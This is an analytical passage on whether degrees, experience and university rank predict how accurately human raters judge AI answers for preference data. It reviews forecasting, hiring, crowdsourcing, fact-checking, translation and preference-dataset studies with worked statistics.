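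Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that only testing can identify the accurate people. This may be slightly too pessimistic. The workshops had at most 25 participants, so even in the largest one a correlation had to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The average of the six first-round correlations, weighted by number of participants, is -0.18, which corresponds to a validity of 0.18 (95% confidence interval about -0.02 to 0.36). Status could easily be a weak signal of accuracy. If its validity is 0.18, hiring the top 10% by status would raise average accuracy by about 0.3 standard deviations.

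These correlations are also with status, which peers seem to have based more on experience than on qualifications, since status and a person's highest qualification had a correlation of 0.2 or less in four of the six workshops. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on reputation than against relying on qualifications.

### Getting the size wrong but the order right

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) tested several credentials separately. They first ran an experiment in which almost 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. They used 18 versions, or treatments, with different motivations, such as a bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other people. They then showed 208 academics the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the average score in each of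 the other 15.

None of the credentials was associated with more accurate forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the most cited academics did worse than the least cited. Behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists, although the experiment was about their subject. Academics who had published on a treatment's topic were no better at forecasting its result, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error. The academics had expected their highly cited colleagues to do better.

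DellaVigna and Pope found no sign that the prominent academics rushed the survey or took it less carefully, as they might have if they were too busy to try hard. Forecasters' accuracy on one forecast predicted their accuracy on the others much better than their credentials did, and the link was stronger among non-experts.

The researchers also gave the survey to PhD students in economics, undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. The PhD students did at least as well as the academics. The undergraduates' errors were somewhat larger, the MBA students' larger still, and the online workers' much larger. On this measure, experts as a group were more accurate than non-experts.

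The advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at how accurately people ranked the treatments. The average individual in every group, including the online workers, had a rank-order correlation of about 0.4, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means an order unrelated to the true one.

This happened because non-experts tended to guess too low for all the treatments. A quarter of the online workers gave forecasts averaging at least 200 points below the true scores, and almost none of the academics did. Suppose two treatments produced average scores of 2,000 and 1,900. An academic might forecast 1,960 and 1,880, and an online worker might forecast 1,700 and 1,620. The worker's errors are about ten times as large, but both correctly predict which treatment will do better.

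Preference data also rank answers, and a reward model trained on them learns only from the difference between two answers' scores. If a non-expert scores every answer too high or too low by about the same amount, the error cancels out when two answers are compared. Experts could therefore have a large advantage at scoring answers out of ten but a much smaller one at choosing between two answers.

  

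Some comparisons still require knowledge of the subject. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters were judging what motivates people, which almost everyone has some experience of. When someone compares two AI answers, the rater's error often affects only one of them, so it doesn't cancel out. For example, if one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and the other a safe one, a rater who knows nothing about the drug will miss what makes the first answer worse.

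No group was very good at ordering the treatments. With bell-shaped distributions, a rank-order correlation of 0.4 means ordering about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Experts and non-experts may do equally well on a task that is hard for everyone but very differently on one that experts have mastered. The researchers also worked out the order from the forecasters' numerical forecasts, so the forecasters never compared two treatments directly.

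In a later study covering a much wider range of research, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a reason to worry about interviews that reward people for sounding confident.

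UCLA Anderson Review reports, however, that in another set of forecasts, social scientists who had published on the specific topic were more accurate, while those who were more confident were not. So knowledge of a narrow topic may sometimes help even where rank and general field don't.

### What predicts performance at work

Employers have been testing selection signals for much longer than AI companies have. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined many earlier studies, most of which measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and this noise makes every signal look weaker than it is. The researchers corrected for it by dividing each correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For tests of job knowledge, the raw correlation was 0.31 and the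 reliability was 0.60, so the corrected validity is 0.31/√0.60, or 0.40.

The last column of this table applies the selection formula to their estimates:

| Signal | Validity | Expected gain from hiring the top 10%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.54 |
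| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 | 0.12 |

A work sample is a test in which applicants do part of the job. On these figures, its gain is more than three times that of years of education.

The education figure is the least certain in the table. A 1998 review took it from research published in 1984, and Sackett and colleagues had too little information to re-estimate it, so they left it out of their comparison. It also describes how well years of education in any subject predict performance across all jobs. A chemistry degree could be a much better predictor of how well someone rates chemistry answers.

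Research on knowledge tests suggests that they predict performance better when they match the job. Across 164 studies, some of which used tests with little relevance to the job, the raw correlation between test scores and performance was 0.22. In the 59 studies with job-specific tests, it was 0.31. This supports asking for mathematicians to check proofs, and counts against asking for graduates of prestigious colleges to judge "general topics".

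Sackett and colleagues' estimates are lower than the ones psychologists relied on for years, partly because earlier researchers made larger statistical corrections. The 1998 review put work samples at 0.54 and job knowledge tests at 0.48, compared with 0.10 for education and 0.18 for experience. Direct tests predict much better than education or experience in both sets of estimates.

Supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of accurate judgement. A supervisor may reward punctuality or friendliness, neither of which helps anyone spot a false claim in an AI answer. The low validity of experience also applies to experience before hiring, and it is an average over many occupations, some of which probably teach people much more than others.

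### University rank

In a 2020 article in the NZ Herald, Taras and colleagues describe following 28,339 students from 294 universities for two months while the students worked in international teams on consulting projects for real companies. After adjusting for age, gender and year of study, they found that performance improved by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher a student's university stood in a global ranking. Students from a top university did 19% better than students from an average one, about 10,000 places lower.

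Most recruiters who care about rank are choosing within a far narrower range. If performance changes steadily with rank, a student from the 50th university would do less than 1% better than one from the 500th, so choosing Mercor's "top 50" cutoff over its "top-500" cutoff would make very little difference. But the relationship might be steeper near the top. The article also gives percentages instead of correlations, so its figures can't go into the selection formula.

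The students from higher-ranked universities also scored better in cognitive ability, English and technical writing, and knew more about the subject of their project. All of these could help a rater, and a recruiter can test for them. The students were no more motivated than other students, and some were less friendly and more prone to conflict, but this matters less for a rater who works alone.

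The evidence is stronger for university selectivity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, compared with about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

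This is a big difference, and checking a tempting answer before accepting it is very close to what a good rater does. But half of the students at the elite universities still failed. A company that wanted 50 people who could solve the puzzle could find them among 100 students from the elite group or 500 from the other, but either way it would have to give them the puzzle to know who they were. One puzzle is a very small sample of anyone's reasoning, so a real test would need many different questions.

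### When experience produces expertise

Kahneman, who studied how experts' intuitions go wrong, and Klein, who studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are remarkably good, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They argue that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

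Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. They could do this because the infections produced real signs, and because they had seen many sick babies and found out what happened to them. But in one long-running study, highly educated experts forecasting political events years ahead did no better than people who read newspapers, probably because history is too irregular for anyone to learn which signs predict events.

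In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise in groups such as chess masters, mathematicians, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts. He also found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers performed poorly. Many people in both groups have impressive credentials, so a credential alone doesn't show whether someone comes from a profession with real expertise.

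Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A licence covers the whole profession, so a company that recruits licensed auditors to rate answers about fraud may get people who are skilled mainly in other parts of auditing.

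Credentials should predict accurate ratings best in fields that meet these conditions. Programmers can run their code and see whether it works, often within seconds, so experienced programmers have had thousands of chances to learn what faulty code looks like. A therapist who suggests one approach to a grieving client rarely finds out how another would have worked. A software engineer's experience may well predict good ratings of code better than a therapist's licence predicts good ratings of emotional support.

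Rating AI answers is a poor way to acquire expertise unless the company provides feedback. Most comparisons have no answer key, so raters can do thousands without learning which ones they got wrong. Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who checked hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the examinations spread the disease and made the hunches come true. Similarly, if reviewers reward raters for agreeing with the majority, the raters could become very good at predicting the majority's answer, whether or not it is right.

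People with real knowledge don't always apply it consistently. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test results. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own diagnoses, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used only what the clinicians already knew, but applied it the same way every time. A rater with a doctorate would have the same problem as the clinicians if they judged the two-hundredth answer less carefully than the first.

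Academics don't usually record their predictions about experiments, let alone have them scored, so Kahneman and Klein would expect them to develop little expertise in making such predictions. The forecasting studies' weak results for rank and citations are therefore good evidence about judgements made without feedback, but much weaker evidence about whether credentials predict a programmer's ability to find a bug. Burgman and colleagues note that experts' estimates of facts in their own field are generally better than laypeople's.

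### The problem of studying only experts

The main objection to the studies of scientists and academics is that nearly everyone in them was already highly qualified. When a study includes only people with similar credentials, the correlation between credentials and performance shrinks, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

In a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons about drug safety with known answers, people with no training get 55 right on average, and people with a PhD in pharmacology get 85. The standard deviation within each group is 8, and the PhDs' scores are unrelated to the rank of their university. A researcher who tests only PhDs would report that credentials don't predict accuracy. But in a sample that is half PhDs and half untrained people, each group's average is 15 points from the overall average, the overall standard deviation is 17, and the correlation between having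 a PhD and accuracy is 15/17, or 0.88. A company that replaced the PhDs with untrained people would get 30 fewer correct answers per 100 comparisons on average.

Studying only people who score highly on a signal can greatly weaken the observed correlation without removing it completely. If a signal has a validity of 0.5 among all applicants, and a researcher studies only the top 10% on that signal, the correlation will be about 0.23.

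How much range restriction matters depends on how the study's participants were selected. Sackett and colleagues calculate that selecting the top 10% of people on a signal reduces that signal's standard deviation to 41% of its original size. Selecting the top 10% on a different measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the signal reduces it only to 89%. Range restriction is therefore a serious problem when studying degrees among people recruited for their degrees, but a small one when studying, for example, reading test scores among people hired after an interview.

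Burgman and colleagues' first-round results look a bit like range restriction. In the two workshops where every participant had a relevant postgraduate qualification, high-status people were slightly less accurate (status and error had correlations of 0.22 and 0.19). In the other four workshops, they were more accurate (correlations between -0.31 and -0.39). But this pattern may well be chance, because it disappeared in the second round, when one of the all-postgraduate workshops had the strongest correlation of all between higher status and lower error.

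The objection applies less to DellaVigna and Pope's study, because it included people with little training. In this wider group, academics made smaller errors than the other forecasters but were no better at ranking the outcomes. PhD students did at least as well as professors, so a completed doctorate does not explain the academics' smaller errors.

Range restriction is a good argument for only some credential filters. If a company is deciding whether chemists or members of the public should rate chemistry answers, studies of chemists alone will understate the value of training. But if it has already decided to hire only chemists with PhDs and is choosing between universities, it needs the correlation between university rank and accuracy among chemists with PhDs, because the gap between chemists and the public isn't evidence that rank matters.

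Applicants may also already be a restricted group. Most of InstructGPT's surveyed raters had a degree, even though OpenAI didn't require one. If 90% of applicants have a degree, those who do are only 0.33 standard deviations above the average applicant on that signal. Even with a validity of 0.5, requiring a degree would gain only 0.17 standard deviations. With the same validity in a pool where only 10% have a degree, it would gain 1.5.

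## Questions with a right answer: when subject knowledge helps

The case for hiring experts is strongest when a question has a right answer that most people don't know. Even then, a company could ask several cheaper raters and take the majority's answer. Whether this works depends on how often each rater is right.

### When laypeople can replace an expert

Suppose five raters independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

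P(majority right) = 10p³(1 - p)² + 5p⁴(1 - p) + p⁵

If five raters judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, and adding raters lowers that further, to about 15% with 25 raters.

Five laypeople who are each right 75% of the time could replace an expert who is right 90% of the time. Matching the expert would take about 40 laypeople who are right 60% of the time, or about 160 who are right 55% of the time. If an expert costs ten times as much as a layperson, only the group of five saves money.

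The laypeople's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose they are right 85% of the time on 80 ordinary questions but only 35% of the time on 20 questions with a tempting wrong answer. Their average is still 75%, but five of them voting together would get about 83% right instead of 90%. A huge crowd would do slightly worse, at 80%, because it would get every ordinary question right and every tricky one wrong. (The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, and people with similar backgrounds often share mistakes.)

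When a question has more than two possible answers, a crowd's most popular answer can be right even if most people in the crowd are wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is as popular as the right one.

### Science questions

Non-experts sometimes do well even on technical material. *MSCINLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024) asked people how two sentences from a computing research paper were related, such as whether the second contrasted with the first or followed from it. Three experts with a background in the relevant field picked the right one of four labels 89% of the time on average, compared with 79% for three people with no background in any of the fields covered. If the non-experts' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three would be right about 89% of the time, the same as one expert.

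Real non-experts probably get the same technical sentences wrong, so three of them would likely do a bit worse than this. But the test favours experts. A different group of experts had already labelled the sentence pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the majority label matched the one implied by the paper's linking word, such as "therefore". This removed many of the pairs that confuse experts.

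Non-experts do far worse than experts on *GPQA* (2023), Rein and colleagues' set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34% right, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

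A large crowd of these non-experts might find the right answer if their wrong votes were split evenly, with about 22% going to each wrong option. But if one wrong option attracted 40% of the votes, a larger crowd would be more likely to choose it. Rein and colleagues tried to write questions that a web search couldn't answer, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably much larger than on questions people usually ask a chatbot.

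The non-experts in GPQA had a similar level of training in other subjects. GPQA is therefore good evidence that subject knowledge helps, and good evidence against treating a PhD as a general sign of accuracy. A physicist judging answers about organic chemistry may be much closer in accuracy to a layperson than to a chemist.

Crowds can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 crowdworkers label short segments from the summaries of 200 biomedical papers as background, purpose, method, finding or other. Twenty workers labelled each segment in each of two versions of the interface. The most common label matched a biomedical expert's only 48% of the time in one version and 44% in the other.

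Most individual crowdworkers matched the expert only 20% to 30% of the time, although they had passed a qualification task and had good records on the platform. The researchers then dropped workers they had caught doing poor work and gave more weight to those who seemed more reliable. With the better interface, this raised accuracy to 81.5%.

A PhD student in informatics, working outside their own field, chose the same label as the biomedical expert 86% of the time. The student knew the labelling scheme well and paid close attention, so most of the gap between the crowd and the expert seems to come from care and familiarity with the task, and much less from biomedical knowledge. But the answer key was the judgement of one expert who had helped design the scheme, so some of the student's answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

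### News stories

Fact-checking is the best-known case of laypeople doing about as well as professionals. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening sentence.

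The three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (such as true, misleading or false) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When laypeople could also see who had published the article, the average rating from a politically balanced group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, which wasn't significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

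This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating and therefore easier to predict. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the other three would have a correlation with their average of 0.62 × √3/√(1 + 2 × 0.62), or about 0.72. By this measure, 22 laypeople came close to matching one fact-checker. That is still impressive, given that they spent about 36 seconds on each rating and ten ratings cost about $0.90.

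Political knowledge helped in the way the voting formula suggests. When the researchers used only the more knowledgeable half of the laypeople, they needed roughly half as many to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement. But in crowds of 26, this restriction brought no significant improvement. The laypeople were fairly well educated, since about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a much less encouraging result. They sent each of a set of popular new articles from sources known for publishing false stories to professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans within a day or so of publication. The researchers report in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) that a single fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Random and politically balanced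 crowds agreed with the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time, and crowds with high political knowledge 64%. More complex ways of combining the crowd's answers raised agreement to 68% at best.

The researchers point to several differences between the two studies. Allen and colleagues included mainstream news, which laypeople judge better, and many of their articles were months or years old, so the facts were better established. Their raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, while Godel and colleagues showed raters the whole article.

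False stories are also designed to fool people, so most laypeople probably make the same mistake on some of them, and adding more laypeople doesn't help with those. A fluent AI answer with a made-up fact can mislead raters just as much, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

### Translations and search results

A smooth translation can have the wrong meaning, and a rater who isn't good at both languages may not notice. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators score translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. Each text had ten translations, some by people and the rest by machines. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, both from English to German and from Chinese to English. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human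 translations seventh.

The crowdworkers barely distinguished between the versions. Their average scores for English to German ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each average covers more than 1,400 segments, so random errors should mostly have cancelled out, and hiring more of the same crowdworkers would probably not have helped.

A similar problem arose in an official evaluation of the same systems, even though its raters were a mix of researchers and translators. One of the English-to-German translations was by linguists who had reworded an existing translation as much as possible. The professional translators ranked it third, above all the machine translations, but it came last in the official evaluation. That evaluation used a different scale and covered fewer segments, so the comparison isn't clean, but highly qualified raters clearly aren't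 enough by themselves.

Freitag and colleagues' study had no independent answer key. A separate group of professional translators marked the errors in each version, and their ranking mostly agreed with the first group's. This shows that the crowd missed things professionals notice, though ordinary readers might not care about all of them.

Similarly, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project across 11 languages in which crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. But professionals don't always agree with each other about individual sentences. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of professionals marking errors of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English.

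Researchers test search engines by asking people which documents are relevant to a query. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared "gold" judges, who had written the queries and were experts in that kind of search, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written the queries, and "bronze" judges, who weren't experts and hadn't written the queries. Agreement between the three groups was low. Their judgements also produced small but consistent differences in how the search engines ranked against each other, and the researchers concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts.

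Gold judges know what they were looking for when they wrote the query, and other people don't gain that knowledge by having a degree. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot a question may know better than any expert whether the answer was what they needed, though not whether it was correct.

The choice of judge may matter less when the aim is only to rank systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that new judges often disagreed about individual documents in a more recent test collection, but the ranking of search systems stayed stable. Errors on individual items can cancel out when averaged across a system's results. A reward model is more exposed to these errors because it learns from individual comparisons.

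### Texts that divide experts

Experts disagree on some questions that seem to have a right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as judging whether a text presents climate change as a security issue. The three researchers, all PhD students in politics or public policy, labelled the texts themselves and compared their labels with those of 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models.

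For two of the tasks, they also recruited five specialists with PhDs who worked on the exact topic. Each labelled 20 texts, half of which the language models mostly agreed on and half of which divided them:

| Agreement within each group | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with PhDs | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

Both trained groups were far more consistent than the crowd on the easy texts, but this advantage disappeared on the hard texts. Agreement of 60% is very low, since random guessing between two labels would produce 50%.

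These rates measure agreement, but they can give a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose every text has a right answer, and two specialists are each right with probability a and make mistakes independently. The probability that they agree, either because both are right or because both are wrong, is a² + (1 - a)². Agreement of 93% implies that each is right about 96% of the time, and agreement of 60% implies about 72%. If some of the hard texts have no right answer, as Nakamura and colleagues argue, it makes little sense to ask how accurate the specialists were on them.

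Better instructions may help more than better-qualified raters in such cases. For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three PhD students, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The original instructions were the problem, but a company that saw the disagreement might have concluded that it needed more senior raters.

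### Separating degrees from knowledge

Most of these studies compare groups that differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Main difference between the groups | What it mostly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sadat and Caragea | Background in the field or none | Topic knowledge |
| Rein and colleagues | Advanced training in this subject or another | Topic knowledge, at a similar level of education |
| He and colleagues | Biomedical expert, informatics student or crowd | Topic knowledge and care |
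| Allen and colleagues | Fact-checkers who did research or laypeople who didn't | Profession and time spent |
| Godel and colleagues | Fact-checkers or ordinary people | Profession |
| Freitag and colleagues | Professional translators or crowd | Profession |
| Bailey and colleagues | Wrote the query, knew the task or neither | Knowledge of the task and of the searcher's aim |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Topic specialists or PhD students | Topic knowledge |

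The effect of a rater's profession is especially hard to interpret. Professional translators know both languages, have practised spotting errors and may take more care because their reputation depends on it. Allen and colleagues chose their fact-checkers through extensive vetting and a trial task, so the fact-checkers had already shown they could do the work. None of these studies compares graduates of differently ranked universities.

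Nakamura and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a degree, because they recorded each crowdworker's education, relevant coursework and answer to a question testing political knowledge. At first, people with a bachelor's degree seemed to agree with the PhD students about 5 percentage points more often. After the researchers accounted for the other characteristics and for which task each person did, the difference fell to 3.3 points (standard error 3.7). The corresponding differences were 2.0 points for political knowledge and -1.8 points for coursework, and none of the three was distinguishable from zero.

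This is weak evidence that a degree is useless. The data are still consistent with a 10-point advantage, a single question is a poor test of political knowledge, and agreement with three PhD students isn't the same as accuracy. The specialists had finished their PhDs and knew the topics much better, but they agreed with each other no more often than the PhD students did. For this kind of task, careful reading and general training in politics may be enough. But the PhD students had also prepared the instructions, which gave them an advantage that ordinary raters with the same education wouldn't have.

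Subject knowledge may help more on GPQA than on the text-labelling tasks because GPQA answers depend more on specialised facts. A question about a chemical reaction may be impossible to answer without knowledge of chemistry. But the instructions for labelling a political speech contain most of what a rater needs, so extra knowledge adds little. A company could decide which tasks need experts by how much each depends on specialised facts, instead of setting one education requirement for all of them.

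### Checking models that outscore experts

On exam-style questions, a company can no longer safely assume that an expert knows more than the model they are checking. The strongest models now score well above the 65% that experts got on GPQA. On the political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the PhD students about as often as the students agreed with each other. In search, *Variations in Relevance Judgments* concludes that its test collection can no longer meaningfully separate the best systems from human judges.

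Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 95% right, and an expert who answers them independently gets 85% right. The expert correctly answers 425 of the 500 questions the model gets wrong, but incorrectly answers 1,425 that the model gets right. When the two disagree, the expert is right only 23% of the time. A company that always sided with the expert would reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%.

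The expert in this example is quite good and would have been very useful for checking a model that was right 60% of the time. A degree in the subject is an even weaker sign that someone can find the remaining errors, because these are often errors that most graduates would also make or miss.

A mathematician may find the gap in a proof they could not have written, and a doctor who has forgotten a dose can look it up if the company allows search tools. Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators saw a larger difference between human and machine translations when they had to mark every error than when they gave a single score. An expert who has to point to the exact mistake is also easier to check than one who only picks the better answer.

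Less accurate raters can also help if their mistakes differ from the model's. In He and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone matched the biomedical expert 83.6% of the time, and crowdworkers alone at most 81.5%. Combining the two raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the crowdworkers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only 2 of the 16 pairings of interface and voting method that the researchers tried did better than GPT-4 alone.

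## Comparing answers: experts against crowdworkers, and experts against each other

When comparisons have no answer key, researchers often check whether experts choose differently from crowdworkers and whether experts agree with each other.

### Two pools judging the same answers

The most direct evidence is Jha's analysis of MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers from six models. Jha reduced their five-point ratings to three labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie.

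A pool of two people has no majority when they disagree, so Jha's main analysis covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and one pool called a tie while the other picked a winner on 14.4%.

Across all 10,461 comparisons, the pools pick opposite winners 2.5% of the time if every split between a pool's raters counts as a tie. The rate rises to 29.8% if a split instead goes to the first answer whenever either rater chose it, and otherwise to the second.

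The 9.2% could arise without any difference in expertise, because two pairs of people from the same pool would sometimes pick opposite winners too. The two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so individual choices involve a lot of chance. In a hypothetical pool where every rater has a 66% chance of choosing the more popular answer, an 18% chance of calling a tie and a 16% chance of choosing the less popular answer, two raters would disagree 51% of the time. On comparisons where the members of each pair agree with each other, two pairs from this pool would give different labels 21% of the time and pick opposite winners 9% of the time.

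The example's results are very close to Jha's, even though everyone in it comes from the same pool. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would probably lower the last two figures, so some of the gap in MultiPref may well be a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. But that difference could be much smaller than 23.6% or 9.2% suggests. A simple check would be whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with each other, but Jha reports only how often experts disagree with each other.

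In MT-Bench, Jha's other dataset, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed with one another, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two qualified groups differed about as much as experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it makes the gap in MultiPref look less specific to credentials.

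### Identical rankings and a lean towards the crowd

Jha also ranked the six MultiPref models by win rate, once using the experts' labels and once using the crowd's. The two rankings were identical, although changing the pool shifted each model's win rate by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha puts the chance that they would swap places at 38%. The chance that at least one model would move was 28%. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, that chance would be 86%, and with twenty, a move would be almost certain. These estimates assume that changing the pool affects each model independently, which is hard to check with six models. Still, a short ranking that stays the same is weak evidence that the choice of pool doesn't matter, and even weaker evidence about individual comparisons.

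Three AI judges matched the crowd's majority more often (46.9% to 53.8% of the time) than the experts' majority (42.7% to 46.9%). The gap ranged from 3.7 to 6.9 points depending on the judge. Under the method Jha had planned to use as the main one, the gap was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges it wasn't clearly different from zero.

Nobody knows why the judges lean this way. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but had no information about the training data and couldn't test this. If so, the judges' agreement with the crowd is not evidence that the crowd is right, because the judges learned from similar people.

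The judges were also very unstable, which makes them poorly suited to settling disagreements between two groups of people. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items. When Jha changed only the required format of one judge's verdicts, the new verdicts matched the old ones just 47.2% of the time.

### Why a difference doesn't show who is right

Suppose experts and crowdworkers compare two answers about how to move photos off an old phone. The experts prefer one that is complete but dense, and the crowdworkers prefer one that is easier to follow but leaves out a step. The experts are right if skipping the step deletes the photos, but the crowdworkers have a better sense of what helps if most people would manage without the step and would give up halfway through the dense answer. The recorded labels would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which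 group judged better.

Finding out who is right would require deciding what the comparison is for and then collecting other evidence, for example by watching people follow each set of instructions. MultiPref has no such evidence, so a company that switched from crowdworkers to experts would change some of its labels without knowing whether the new ones were better.

The problem remains even where the difference between pools is too large and consistent to be due to chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers from leading creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of short excerpts in the style of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, without knowing which was which.

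When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. The published odds imply that they chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, compared with about 57% for general readers. Random choices would move a group's rate towards 50% but not past it, so the two groups had different tastes.

The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 against 0.08). They may have been better at recognising good prose, or writing programmes may have taught them to like the same things. They had written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. A literary magazine should probably trust the trained readers, but a company that wants to please ordinary readers has a reason to listen to the general readers.

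The gap also depended on the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a model further on each author's complete works, and this time both groups preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The difference between the groups fell from about 30 points to 12. The researchers attribute the change to the further training, which removed stylistic quirks, such as clichés, that had bothered the trained readers far more. So a company might need expert raters to notice a particular fault but benefit much less from them once it is gone.

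Everyone in this study had been to college. Years of practice at writing and criticising fiction separated the two groups, so a recruiter who asked only for a degree would not have distinguished between them.

### How often experts agree with each other

If experts reliably recognised the better answer, they would usually choose the same one. Two experts comparing answers often agree a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians agreed on 75% of comparisons about nutrition, and ten clinical psychologists agreed on 72% about mental health.

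InstructGPT's screened raters, who didn't need a degree, agreed with each other about as often as the experts did (72.6% of the time). The two groups compared different sets of answers, and one set may have been easier to tell apart, so the similar rates don't show that experts and other raters are equally consistent. But the experts' agreement in these projects isn't unusually high.

How often experts agree depends partly on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI research reports. Any two of the three agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. This pattern is consistent with experts agreeing more where they can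 check the facts.

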